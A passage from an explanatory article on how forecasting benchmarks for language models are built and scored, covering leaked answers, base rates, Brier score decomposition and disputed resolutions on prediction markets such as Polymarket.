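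This stops a forecaster from succeeding by always answering Yes, but the questions are still too specific. Suppose half of a set describes real events like the one in Detroit, and the other half describes altered versions that didn't happen. A forecaster who gives each a realistic chance of 0.1% gets an average Brier score of about 0.50, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time without reading the questions.

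### Reusing old market questions

Another approach is to use questions that people wrote before the event. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with dated news articles, so that a model can forecast each event as if it were still in the future. The people who wrote these questions didn't know the outcomes, but the choice of which questions to include can still reveal them.

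In *Pitfalls*, Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question appears in a 2025 test of resolved questions, the answer must be No. They found that at least 3.8% of one popular question set and 10% of another had this kind of problem. The solution is to include a question only if either answer could have been confirmed by the date of the test.

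Filters can also distort a question set. Ye and colleagues remove events whose actual outcome the market had priced as almost certain. Suppose 100 events each have a favourite priced at 97%, and those odds are accurate. Taken literally, the rule removes the 97 events that the favourite won and keeps the three upsets, which makes the market look less accurate than it was.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) describes the opposite problem in a question set called Hindcast, which includes only Polymarket questions for which earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the eventual winner. This selection favours questions that the posts already answer.

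### How OpenForesight removes leaked answers

OpenForesight is a set of questions made from news for training models to forecast. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) avoid yes/no questions for most of the training because a model can get half of them right by guessing, which rewards bad reasoning. A typical question is who Ukraine's parliament will confirm as prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model gives a name and a probability q that the name is correct, and another model checks whether the name matches the answer, Yulia Svyrydenko.

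A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², so higher is better. If the true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is

p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q².

As with the ordinary Brier score, honest reporting maximizes the expected score, which reaches p² when q equals p. Because p² increases with p, the model should also choose the most likely answer.

DeepSeek-v3 wrote up to three questions for each of 248,321 news articles. Llama 4 Maverick then did most of the filtering.

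| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| After removing questions that the article didn't clearly answer or that weren't about the future | 295,274 |
| After choosing the best question from each article | 157,260 |
| After removing leaked answers | 150,500 |
| After removing numerical answers | 62,279 |
| After removing events before 2024 | 52,183 |

The researchers had told DeepSeek-v3 not to reveal the answer, but over 40% of the questions that Llama selected contained it word for word. Llama replaced the revealing words with general ones, which fixed about 90% of these cases. The software then deleted any question that still contained the exact answer.

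Chandak and colleagues measured the effect of the leaks by training the same small model on different versions of the data. Its forecasts got worse after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, improved after training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed, and improved more after training on only 10,000 questions that had passed every filter. Those 10,000 all came from Forbes, so the source may have made some difference too.

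A search for the exact answer can't catch every clue. "Ukraine's economy minister", for example, would identify Svyrydenko without naming her. Even without such a description, the Ukrainian question reveals that parliament will confirm a new prime minister by 17 July. The forecasting model sees news only up to a month before the resolution date. In mid-June a change of prime minister was far from certain, so the model learns of it from the question.

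The researchers were stricter about the questions for the final test. They used a stronger OpenAI model, o4-mini-high, to write 1,000 questions from five news outlets that they hadn't used for training. They dropped questions that another model couldn't answer with a web search and questions about events that had happened too early. After they checked the rest by hand, 302 remained. The OpenAI model cost about ten times as much as DeepSeek-v3, but in an earlier trial it produced 207 usable questions from 500 articles, or 41%, compared with 21% for the training set.

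The method can also replace outdated questions. *FutureSim* (2026) uses it to test newer AI agents on events after 24 December 2025.

### When models write, check and answer the questions

If the same model writes, checks and answers the questions, the benchmark can miss some of its false beliefs. Suppose a model is convinced that a treaty has a 1% chance of approval, when the true chance is 30%. If it answered a question about the treaty, its expected Brier score would be 0.084 worse than that of a forecaster who knew the true probability. But the model would already have rejected the question as trivial when checking it, so the mistake would never affect its score.

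FutureSearch didn't apply its triviality filter, but the agents that rated quality also had instructions to mark down questions with almost certain answers. The outside experts can't have detected wrongly rejected questions if they saw only questions that had passed. Finding those errors would require reviewing a sample of the roughly 12,500 drafts that the system discarded.

In the FutureSearch results, the question writers and the forecasters may both have overestimated how likely things were to change. The agents that refined the questions aimed for events with a 30% to 70% chance, and the forecasting models gave an average probability of between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. The forecasters might have made the same mistake on questions written by people, so this doesn't prove that the writing method was responsible.

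Gemini 3 Pro achieved the best score and also did most of the resolving, so a misreading that affected both its forecast and its resolution would count in its favour. This probably made little difference, because a human check of 100 questions found only two with the wrong Yes or No answer.

Using models from different companies, as Chandak and colleagues did, should help with some of these problems. Llama detected leaked answers that DeepSeek-v3 had left in. But models from different companies may share factual errors because they learned from much the same material, and these errors, unlike leaked answers, can't be seen in the text itself. Bosse and colleagues don't say which model wrote their questions, so it is difficult to judge how independent the question writers and forecasters were.

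Nobody seems to have tested directly for shared blind spots, though the experiment would be fairly simple. Two models could each write questions from the same articles and then forecast both sets. Suppose each model scores 0.14 on its own questions and 0.17 on the other's. A difference in difficulty between the sets can't explain this, because each model did worse on the other's questions. A third set, written by people from the same articles, could reveal mistakes that both models share.

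## Why do most questions resolve No, and what does that do to scores?

Of the 1,499 questions that FutureSearch's system wrote for late 2025, 436 (29.1%) resolved Yes and 1,058 (70.6%) resolved No. The resolving software cancelled the other five. The share of questions that resolve Yes is the *base rate* of the set. Low base rates also occur when people write the questions. On Metaculus, the base rate is about 30%, according to Bosse and colleagues. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) built a set of 8,041 questions from news events. In that set, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved Yes.

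### Deadlines, announcements and wording

Many questions resolve No because the event happens only after the deadline. For example, if a regulator is certain to approve a drug within the year starting 15 October, and every day is equally likely, the chance of approval by 31 December is 78/365, or 21%.

Institutions also tend to be slow to act on their announcements. Bosse and colleagues noticed that questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within about three months almost always resolved No. Their examples include EU policy deadlines and dates by which Canada Post and its union would ratify new labour agreements. A system that takes its question ideas from the news will keep finding such plans, because journalists report the announcements.

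The chance of Yes also falls as time passes without the event. If something has a 20% chance of happening over a year, at a constant rate, and hasn't happened yet, it has an 11% chance after six months and a 5% chance after nine. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which runs a yearly prediction contest, complained that many of the 2025 questions seemed like "linear interpolation from base rate to zero".

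A question worded in the usual way, "Will X happen?", resolves Yes for one outcome and No for all others. Coco Gauff, for example, was one of several candidates for player of the year. If five players had equal chances, a question about each would produce one Yes and four Noes. Precise criteria make Yes even less likely. One FutureSearch question could resolve Yes only if the US Department of Justice published both a letter and written guidance by 31 December. If an event depends on three independent conditions, each with a 70% chance, it happens only 34% of the time.

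Question writers also choose events that would be big news. FutureSearch's system generated a question about whether a NATO country would shoot down a crewed Russian military aircraft in its airspace before the end of the year. This was unlikely, but the question was worth asking because a shootdown would matter so much.

No is usually the *status-quo outcome*, in which nothing changes by the deadline, but in ForecastBench's question about Summer McIntosh's swimming record, Yes meant that the record would stand. Some of FutureSearch's No resolutions may be wrong, since an AI resolver can take a lack of news as proof that nothing happened.

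### The score for ignoring every question

Imagine a forecaster who doesn't read the questions and answers every one with the base rate, b. A share b of the questions resolve Yes, each scoring (1 − b)², and the rest resolve No, each scoring b². The average Brier score is

b(1 − b)² + (1 − b)b² = b(1 − b).

Of the 1,494 FutureSearch questions with an outcome, 29.2% resolved Yes. Forecasting 29.2% on every question gives a score of 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Knowing the base rate therefore improves the score by 0.043 without any research.

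The forecaster doesn't need to know b exactly, because a constant answer c scores b(1 − b) + (c − b)². Someone who borrowed the 30% figure from Metaculus would also have scored 0.207, to three decimal places, and a guess of 40% would have scored 0.218.

This baseline gives a better idea of what the models achieved. The last column of the table is the share of the constant forecaster's error that each model removed.

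| Forecaster | Brier score | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 | 28% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 | 13% |
| Always 29.2% | 0.207 | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's error was 28% lower than the error from always answering 50%. But the constant forecast alone achieves more than half of that reduction.

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, made the same comparison on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions. On questions that resolved after the models' training, the constant forecast scored 0.216, which corresponds to a base rate of about 32% if Yes was the rarer answer. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% lower. The smaller of two Qwen models scored 0.234, worse than the constant forecast. The models were given only the wording of each question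 and couldn't search for news, which probably explains part of the difference from FutureSearch's results, although the questions were different too.

Scores from different question sets are easy to misread without this baseline. On a set where 10% of questions resolve Yes, forecasting 10% every time scores 0.09, so a score of 0.09 there doesn't necessarily show more skill than 0.134 on another set. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, and concluded that the subject matters more than the choice of Claude model. However, they compared raw scores and didn't report what a constant forecast would have scored on each subject. If 11.5% of the geopolitics questions resolved Yes, forecasting 11.5% every time would also have scored 0.102. The geopolitics score is uncertain in any case, because it comes from only 34 questions.

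The same problem affects ForecastBench. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes about 62% of the variation in individual Brier scores there to differences between questions.

### Where the improvement comes from

A forecaster can beat the constant forecast only by telling likely events from unlikely ones. To measure this, Bosse and colleagues sorted each model's forecasts into ten groups by probability. For group k, let n_k be the number of forecasts, f_k their average and o_k the share of events that happened. With N forecasts in total, the Brier score is approximately

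(1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first term is the *calibration* error, which is zero if events given a 20% chance happen 20% of the time, and likewise for every other group. The second is *refinement*, which is large when outcomes differ greatly between groups. The last term, often called *uncertainty*, is the constant forecaster's score and is the same for everyone. A model's improvement on the constant forecast is therefore its refinement minus its calibration error.

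| Model | Calibration error | Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.013 | 0.085 |
| GPT-5 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.015 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.022 | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.026 | 0.054 |

Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.045. About 0.031 of this came from refinement (separating the events that happened from those that didn't) and 0.013 from calibration. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than GPT-5 but worse overall, because its refinement was lower.

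Calibration alone is a poor measure of skill when most questions resolve the same way. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 questions, each asking whether a particular cardinal will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about which one will be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecaster has a calibration error of 0.0005, mainly because one of the five front-runners wins, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%. But the refinement is 0.0019, and the Brier score is 0.0085, better than the first forecaster's 0.0099.

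### Forecasts above the base rate

The FutureSearch models' average forecasts, 0.37 to 0.42, were well above the base rate. Subtracting the excess from every forecast would improve the Brier score by at least the square of the excess, which is 0.006 for a model with an average of 0.37 and 0.016 for one with an average of 0.42. The larger improvement is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody could have known the exact base rate until the questions resolved, but Metaculus's 30% would have been a good guess.

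Yes usually means that something changes, so the simplest explanation is that the models expected too much change. Turtel and colleagues provide some support for this. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, on 7,076 questions, rewarding it according to the Brier score. Its score on the test questions improved from 0.186 to 0.165. The constant forecast would have scored 0.204, so the model's error was 9% below that of the constant forecast before training and 19% below it afterward.

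After training, the model gave low probabilities much more often. Turtel and colleagues found that its average calibration error, measured in probability rather than squared probability, fell from 0.110 to 0.057. Its ability to rank events improved much less. The chance that it gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to one that didn't rose from 72.5% to 75.1%. Much of what the model learned may simply have been that news-based questions usually resolve No.

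Hedging could produce the same pattern. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that models often avoided extreme probabilities, even with market data in the prompt. Suppose a model's underlying estimates are right and average 29%, but it moves each one halfway towards 50% before answering. Its forecasts will average about 40%, even though it doesn't overestimate the chance of change. The high forecasts can help distinguish the two explanations. Of the events the model rates at 80%, more than 80% will happen if it is hedging, and fewer than 80% if it overestimates the chance of change.

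### Experiments on change and the status quo

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) gave 16 models 60 invented scenarios and asked separately for the probability of success and the probability of failure. The two answers should add up to 100%, but the average total was 4 to 17 percentage points too high for 14 of the models, 5 points too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8 points too low for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a scenario stated the probability, the models repeated it and the discrepancy disappeared.

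Cho and Koshiyama interpret a total above 100% as optimism, but their formula doesn't measure optimism. A model that gives success 90% and failure 10% gets a bias of zero even if it is too optimistic, while one that gives 60% to both gets a bias of 20 points. The results fit better with a tendency to overrate whichever event the question names. Forecasting questions usually name a change, so this tendency would look like an expectation of change.

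*HouseholdBench* (2026) seems to point the other way, but the models it tested could still have had sensible probabilities. It asked three leading models for predictions about real households and found that they chose the most common category, usually the status quo, too often. The excess was largest for the next month's employment status of people out of work. GPT-6 Astra, the most extreme case, chose the most common category for every person on five of nine tasks. However, a forecaster who has to name one category should name the most likely one. If every unemployed worker has a 75% chance of still being unemployed next month, the best guess is "unemployed" for all of them, even though a quarter will find work or stop looking.

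A more controlled experiment found no clear effect. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote 32 everyday decisions with two options each and asked how likely it was that a given option was better for the person. Randomly labelling one option as the current arrangement made no confirmed difference. Advice from an informed adviser moved the answers by more than five percentage points, so the method could detect an effect that large. Jhang cautions that this doesn't prove there is no effect, and cites two earlier studies that disagree, one in which models preferred change and one in which they preferred the status quo. All of these experiments concern which option is better, so a model could prefer the status quo and still overestimate how often things change.

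### Near-certain questions

A low base rate often comes with many questions whose answers are almost certain, and these make forecasters look more alike. For example, a good forecaster might score 0.15 and a mediocre one 0.20 on 200 uncertain questions. If the benchmark then adds 300 questions about events with a true probability of 2%, the good forecaster might answer 2% and the mediocre one 5%.

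| Questions | Good forecaster | Mediocre forecaster | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 uncertain | 0.1500 | 0.2000 | 0.0500 |
| 300 near-certain | 0.0196 | 0.0205 | 0.0009 |
| All 500 | 0.0718 | 0.0923 | 0.0205 |

The gap between the two forecasters' scores shrinks by 59%, although neither forecaster has changed. This doesn't make the gap much harder to detect statistically, because the near-certain questions add very little noise. The main problem is that they take the place of uncertain questions. The margin of error would be 37% narrower with 500 uncertain questions than with 200.

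Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. On such a question, a forecaster with perfect foresight can improve on the Brier score of an accurate price by at most 0.0475 on average, compared with 0.25 on a question priced at 50%. A round with 250 market questions may therefore distinguish between forecasters about as well as one with 125 uncertain questions.

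### Choosing different questions

The obvious remedy is to drop near-certain questions. FutureSearch's unused triviality filter would have changed little, but removing questions priced within 0.05 of 0 or 1 would halve ForecastBench's market pool. FRI could replace them if the platforms supplied enough uncertain questions. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score as long as the filter uses only information from before the forecasts.

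If near-certain questions were removed, the benchmark would no longer test whether a forecaster can spot a badly underrated risk. If the market gives an event 3% and its true chance is 20%, a forecaster who knows this beats the market's Brier score by 0.029 on average, which is a large gain for one question. Good forecasts are also most useful in these cases. Keeping a small random sample of near-certain questions would preserve some of that test.

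Another option is to balance the outcomes by discarding Noes after the questions resolve. For the FutureSearch set, that would mean keeping all 436 Yes questions and a random 436 of the Noes, and discarding the other 622. This is worse than dropping near-certain questions because it uses the answers to choose the questions. Events that each had a 10% chance would happen about 21% of the time in the balanced set, because most of the Noes would be gone. A forecaster who honestly answered 10% would score worse than one who knew about the balancing and answered 21%.

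Lopsided sets are also arguably realistic. From one quarter to the next, most possible wars don't start, most governments don't fall and most announced plans run late. A company deciding whether to prepare for a new regulation needs a forecaster who knows this. On a balanced set, someone who always answered 29% would score 0.293, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Models with inflated forecasts would probably look better calibrated than they are. It makes more sense to keep the set unbalanced and report the constant forecast's score beside the models' scores, as Li and colleagues do.

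Choosing questions that look uncertain beforehand avoids the statistical problem, but FutureSearch's agents tried to do this and still got 29% Yes.

Evaluators could also reword half of the questions so that Yes means no change, asking for example whether the EU will *fail* to publish a regulation by 31 December. This would bring the base rate close to 50%, but it wouldn't make the questions more informative. The Brier score is symmetric, so a forecaster who answers 20% to the original question and 80% to the reversed one gets the same score on both.

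Rewording is more useful as a test of the forecaster. If a model's probabilities for the two versions add up to more than 100%, it is overrating whatever the question names, and the evaluator can measure by how much. The direction of a model's bias is hard to predict. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models leaned towards answering "no" to English questions, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Both tested yes/no answers rather than numerical forecasts, so neither result explains the FutureSearch averages. Asking every question both ways would double the number of forecasts to collect, and the negative versions would be easier to misread.

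### Scoring questions differently

Reporting scores by price band would keep all the questions while preventing the near-certain ones from obscuring the results on the rest. Dominus sorted 423,396 forecasts by how far the market price was from 50%. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%, and the difference between the nearest and farthest bands was 0.035. Among the 90 entries that matched or beat the market, that difference was only 0.013.

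Splitting the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions into five equal price bands would leave about 11 in each, and the margin of error for each band would be more than twice as wide as for the full set. Price bands would work better for the AI systems with thousands of resolved questions, but they wouldn't settle how those systems compare with people.

Another scoring rule, the *logarithmic score*, can give more weight to rare events. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is always zero or negative, and higher is better. If an event happens, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9. The Brier penalties for the same two forecasts are almost identical, at 0.980 and 0.998.

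Paleka and colleagues describe a set with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but answers 50% to the coin flips, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another answers 5% to all the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips, for an average of about 0.10. Compared with answering 50% to every coin flip and 5% to every rare event, the second forecaster's skill lowers the average score about twice as much as the first's.

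The two forecasters show almost equal skill under the logarithmic score. Perfect foresight on the rare events reduces the average penalty by 0.20 per question, because a constant 5% forecast has an average penalty of 0.20 and a perfect forecast has none. If the second forecaster reaches a Brier score of 0.15 by correctly giving one side of each coin flip an 82% chance, the reduction is 0.22.

But the logarithmic score is very sensitive to mistakes in the answers. In a test of 965 questions, the size of Turtel and colleagues' test set, if one event forecast at 0.1% is wrongly recorded as Yes, the average score falls by 0.007. That is more than the 0.005 gap between the two best models in their comparison. Paleka and colleagues show that when some answers are wrong, a forecaster can get a better logarithmic score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true ones. They recommend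 publishing the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score together, which takes little extra work and shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of scoring rule.

### Asking for a name, a number or a date

Open-ended questions avoid the Yes/No imbalance. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking in which company the US government will buy a stake of more than 5% by September 2025. A yes/no version would have to name a company, and the answer for almost any company would be No, so a model could do well by betting on the status quo. It can't do that in the open version, where it has to name the company itself.

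The drawback is that someone has to judge whether the answer matches. Chandak and colleagues used two language models, which agreed on about 97% of responses and were accurate at least 95% of the time in manual checks. Like the question about Ukraine's next prime minister, this one reveals that the event will happen, so it tests whether a forecaster can predict which company is involved, not whether the event will occur.

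When a question is about a count, the forecaster can give a range of values instead of a probability of Yes. FutureSearch asked whether US border officials would report at least 800 pounds of fentanyl seized in November 2025. Totals of 790 and 300 pounds would both resolve the question No, but a forecaster who expected 780 would be close in the first case and far off in the second. FRI's planned quantile questions would capture this difference, though they would also need a simple statistical baseline.

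Asking for dates could do the same for political events. If a regulation appears two weeks after the deadline, a yes/no question resolves No, just as it would if the regulation never appeared. If the question asked for the publication date instead, a forecaster who expected a short delay would get credit for it. If the regulation were still unpublished when the test ended, the evaluators would have to wait for it or score only the probability each forecaster had given to that outcome.

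## How do resolution criteria fail, and who settles a disputed question?

A forecaster's score depends on the recorded outcome, which depends on how someone reads the resolution criteria. The reading is usually obvious. When it isn't, the cause tends to be an undefined word, a missing source, a badly placed deadline, an event the question writer didn't foresee, or a title that doesn't match the detailed rules.

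### Where the wording breaks down

In 2025, Polymarket traders bet more than $59 million on whether the company's own US platform would go live by the end of December. In November the company opened the platform to a small group of testers. According to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025), traders then disagreed about whether it was "live".

Another undefined term came up in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 contest on Metaculus, which included a question on whether an AI-created song would reach the top 20. A reader who had seen only the headline wondered whether a song would count if people wrote it and an AI sang it, or if a musician picked a few backing loops from thousands that an AI had generated. The reader's estimates ranged from 5% to 80%, depending on the criteria. The criteria were on the question's Metaculus page, so a benchmark needs to give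 forecasters the full text, not just the title.

Other questions fail because of their source. Bosse and colleagues report that three questions in FutureSearch's hand-checked sample needed annulment. Two relied on sources that didn't publish the required data, and the third failed because the 2025 US government shutdown halted data collection. A writer can avoid the first problem by checking beforehand that the source publishes the data. For sources that may disappear, *Types of specification problems in forecasting* recommends fallback criteria. Metaculus tries to replace a defunct source with an equivalent one, but this doesn't help if nobody collected the data.

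Deadlines can cause disputes when an event happens before the deadline but is confirmed after it. One Polymarket question was whether Strategy, a company with large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. It sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale in a filing on 1 June. Protos' *Strategy's BTC sale sends Polymarket into disarray* reports that the rules referred to the date of the sale, not the announcement. Polymarket nevertheless added a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. In the final vote, 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market*. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the sale would therefore have been scored as wrong.

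A question can avoid this by giving one date for the event and a later one for the evidence. It also needs to state a time zone. Metaculus uses UTC unless the question specifies otherwise, so an event in Washington at 8 p.m. on 31 December misses a 31 December deadline.

Sometimes events don't match what the question's writer assumed. Metaculus asked whether, before 2026, Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations. Facebook had already introduced one before the question opened, which the writer didn't know, and Metaculus cancelled the question. In 2026, Polymarket asked whether Israel and Hezbollah would reach a ceasefire, but Israel made a truce with the Lebanese government instead. Some traders argued that the truce covered Hezbollah, and the question resolved in their favor.

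The title and the rules can also lead to different answers. Another Polymarket question was whether DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting initiative, would cut $3 billion of diversity contracts before March. The rules relied on the total shown by a tracking website, which was more than $3 billion, but Protos says that figure was based on false claims by DOGE. Someone who investigated the contracts could reach a different answer from someone who read the website.

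Polymarket tells traders that a market's rules, not its title, determine the outcome. Metaculus likewise gives the resolution criteria priority over the background text. It also distinguishes questions about what an organisation will report from questions about what is true, for which the organisation is only a convenient source. It acknowledges that it is often unclear which kind the writer meant.

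### Metaculus and Manifold

Only Metaculus's administrators can resolve its public questions. They resolve a question as Ambiguous if the facts are too uncertain, and annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. Metaculus doesn't score either kind of question. Before April 2023, it resolved both kinds as Ambiguous.

Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract and follows the text where it can. If two careful forecasters reasonably understood the criteria differently, scoring the question would unfairly punish one of them. Administrators may clarify an open question, preferably soon after it opens, because a later change can hurt people who have already forecast. They demand stronger evidence for complaints first raised after a question has closed. They can also correct a wrong resolution.

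Annulled questions aren't scored, so the best forecast is the chance of Yes if the question isn't annulled. If a question has a 20% chance of resolving Yes, a 40% chance of resolving No and a 40% chance of annulment, the best forecast is 33%. If the rules provide a way to reach Yes but no clear way to reach No, Yes is the only outcome that can be scored, and the best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the event. Metaculus treats this imbalance as a reason for annulment.

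On Manifold, a question's creator also resolves it. According to Manifold, creators may use their own judgement, so they can ask questions such as whether they will enjoy the metaverse. Moderators overturn resolutions only in exceptional circumstances. A creator can choose a percentage instead of Yes or No, but only moderators or staff can cancel a question. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* also says that creators should clarify vague criteria, and that moderators may cancel vague questions that inactive creators have abandoned.

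Under this system, personal rules can greatly affect scores. The blogger Zvi, in *Zvi's Manifold Markets House Rules*, reserves the right to resolve a question before its outcome is known if the price is above 95% or below 5%, he agrees with the price, and too little uncertainty remains to make the question interesting. If he resolves a question Yes at an accurate price of 97%, a forecast of 100% gets a perfect score, even though the event still has a 3% chance of not happening.

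### Polymarket's outside judges

Polymarket leaves most of its decisions to UMA, an outside system whose voters hold its cryptocurrency tokens. The process has several steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the proposal stands.
2. An objector puts up an equal bond, and a second round of proposals begins.
3. If someone disputes the second proposal too, traders and token holders debate the evidence online for 24 to 48 hours.
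4. Token holders vote for about 48 hours. Polymarket Guide's *What is UMA?* lists their options as Yes, No, Unknown/50-50 and Too Early.

A disputed question takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket can publish extra context for voters, but its rules forbid changing the question's fundamental intent.

Each vote counts in proportion to the voter's tokens. Ballots stay secret until polling ends, and voters in the minority pay a penalty, as DL News explains. The penalty discourages careless and dishonest voting if most voters support the truth. But when a question's text has two reasonable readings, it also encourages voters to choose the one they expect others to choose. Voters also consider earlier rulings and what Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* calls the "spirit of the market", so reading the rules isn't always enough to predict the result.

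Token holders can vote on questions they have bet on. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation, linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five. One such voter argued that people without a stake spend at most five minutes on research. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had seen no credible evidence of manipulation and blamed the complaints on traders who had lost money.

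A Polymarket spokeswoman told the Journal that these votes decide only 0.2% of contracts. But the votes can involve some of the largest questions on the site.

### The "permanent" peace deal with Iran

One of the biggest disputes was over whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by 15 June 2026. The agreement had to state explicitly that military hostilities between them had ended or would permanently cease, or otherwise signal a lasting end to them, so a temporary ceasefire didn't count.

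Both countries announced an agreement on the weekend of 13–14 June. On Sunday night someone proposed resolving the question as Yes, and others immediately disputed the proposal. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) put total trading on this and related deadlines at more than $345 million.

Supporters of Yes pointed out that both governments had confirmed a deal before the deadline. Donald Trump had called it complete, and Iran's Supreme National Security Council said the two countries had finalised a memorandum. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, had described it as an "immediate and permanent termination of military operations".

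Supporters of No replied that the deal was provisional. According to Ámbito's *El acuerdo entre EEUU e Irán dejó en suspenso millones de dólares*, it reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days, and negotiators planned to sign the memorandum in Switzerland that Friday. Calcalist, however, reported that the two sides had signed on 14 June. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reported that the memorandum also committed both sides to 60 days of talks on a final agreement.

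By Wednesday 17 June, 99% of the voting power had backed Yes, according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). That same day, after the deadline, Trump told reporters that the deal was a memorandum of understanding and that he would resume bombing if he didn't like it (reported in Turkish in *Trump'ın tek bir cümlesi Polymarket'teki 120 milyon dolarlık pazarı karıştırdı*). The question still resolved Yes.

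Some traders objected to the voters as well as the ruling. Ámbito cites a Bloomberg analysis that found nine digital wallets controlled more than half of the tokens used in such votes, and voters don't have to reveal their identities or conflicts of interest. A trader who had bet on No told Calcalist that he expected the countries to sign something, but knew permanent peace was impossible until they settled the nuclear issue.

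He may have been right about the peace, since Frances reports in *US Iran Prediction Market Odds Hit 97%* that Trump declared the framework over by early July, after renewed US strikes and Iranian attacks on shipping. But the rules were about what the agreement stated, not how long the peace would last, so Yes was defensible if the memorandum contained the words Sharif had used. The ruling's weakness was that the evidence for those words came partly from a mediator, while other reports described an interim deal.

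Polymarket keeps trading open during a dispute. 杨, in *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, put trading on the 15 June question at $66 million when the dispute had just begun. It eventually reached $144 million, so more than half of the trading seems to have taken place while people could bet on the ruling.

### What a benchmark inherits

When ForecastBench takes a question from Metaculus, Manifold or Polymarket, it adopts the platform's resolution as the true answer. Karger and colleagues choose heavily traded questions because these tend to be better, and have a language model remove poor ones. However, heavy trading does not guarantee clear wording, since the Iran dispute attracted more bets.

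So a forecaster has to predict both the event and the voters' decision. Suppose that, before the June announcement, a forecaster gave a true permanent settlement a 2% chance and an interim deal a 40% chance. If voters had a 50% chance of accepting an interim deal as permanent, the best forecast would be 2% + 0.4 × 50%, or 22%, with 20 of those points coming from the chance that voters accept an interim deal. An answer of 2% would have an expected Brier score 0.04 worse, even though it matches the forecaster's estimate for a permanent settlement.

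The market price may already include a prediction of how a dispute will be settled. 404 Media describes how Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, wore a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt to a NATO summit in June 2025. Polymarket had a question on whether he would wear a suit before July. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but more than 90% of the voting power opposed Yes in each of three votes. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* says that the price of Yes never rose above 20 cents in the final period, when traders were following the earlier rulings.

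If a benchmark had collected forecasts during that period, a model that gave Yes 90% because newspapers had called the outfit a suit would have scored 0.81. One that copied the market price would have scored 0.04 at worst. Over 57 questions, the number of resolved market questions for the superforecasters, that difference would change the average score by at least 0.0135.

Even with ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment, an odd ruling can distort the comparison more when the market expects it than when it surprises everyone. The tournament board subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the due date, so if a ruling surprises the market, the adjustment offsets much of the penalty for everyone. But if the market expects the ruling, the price scores well, and a forecaster who relied on the ordinary meaning of the question bears almost the full penalty.

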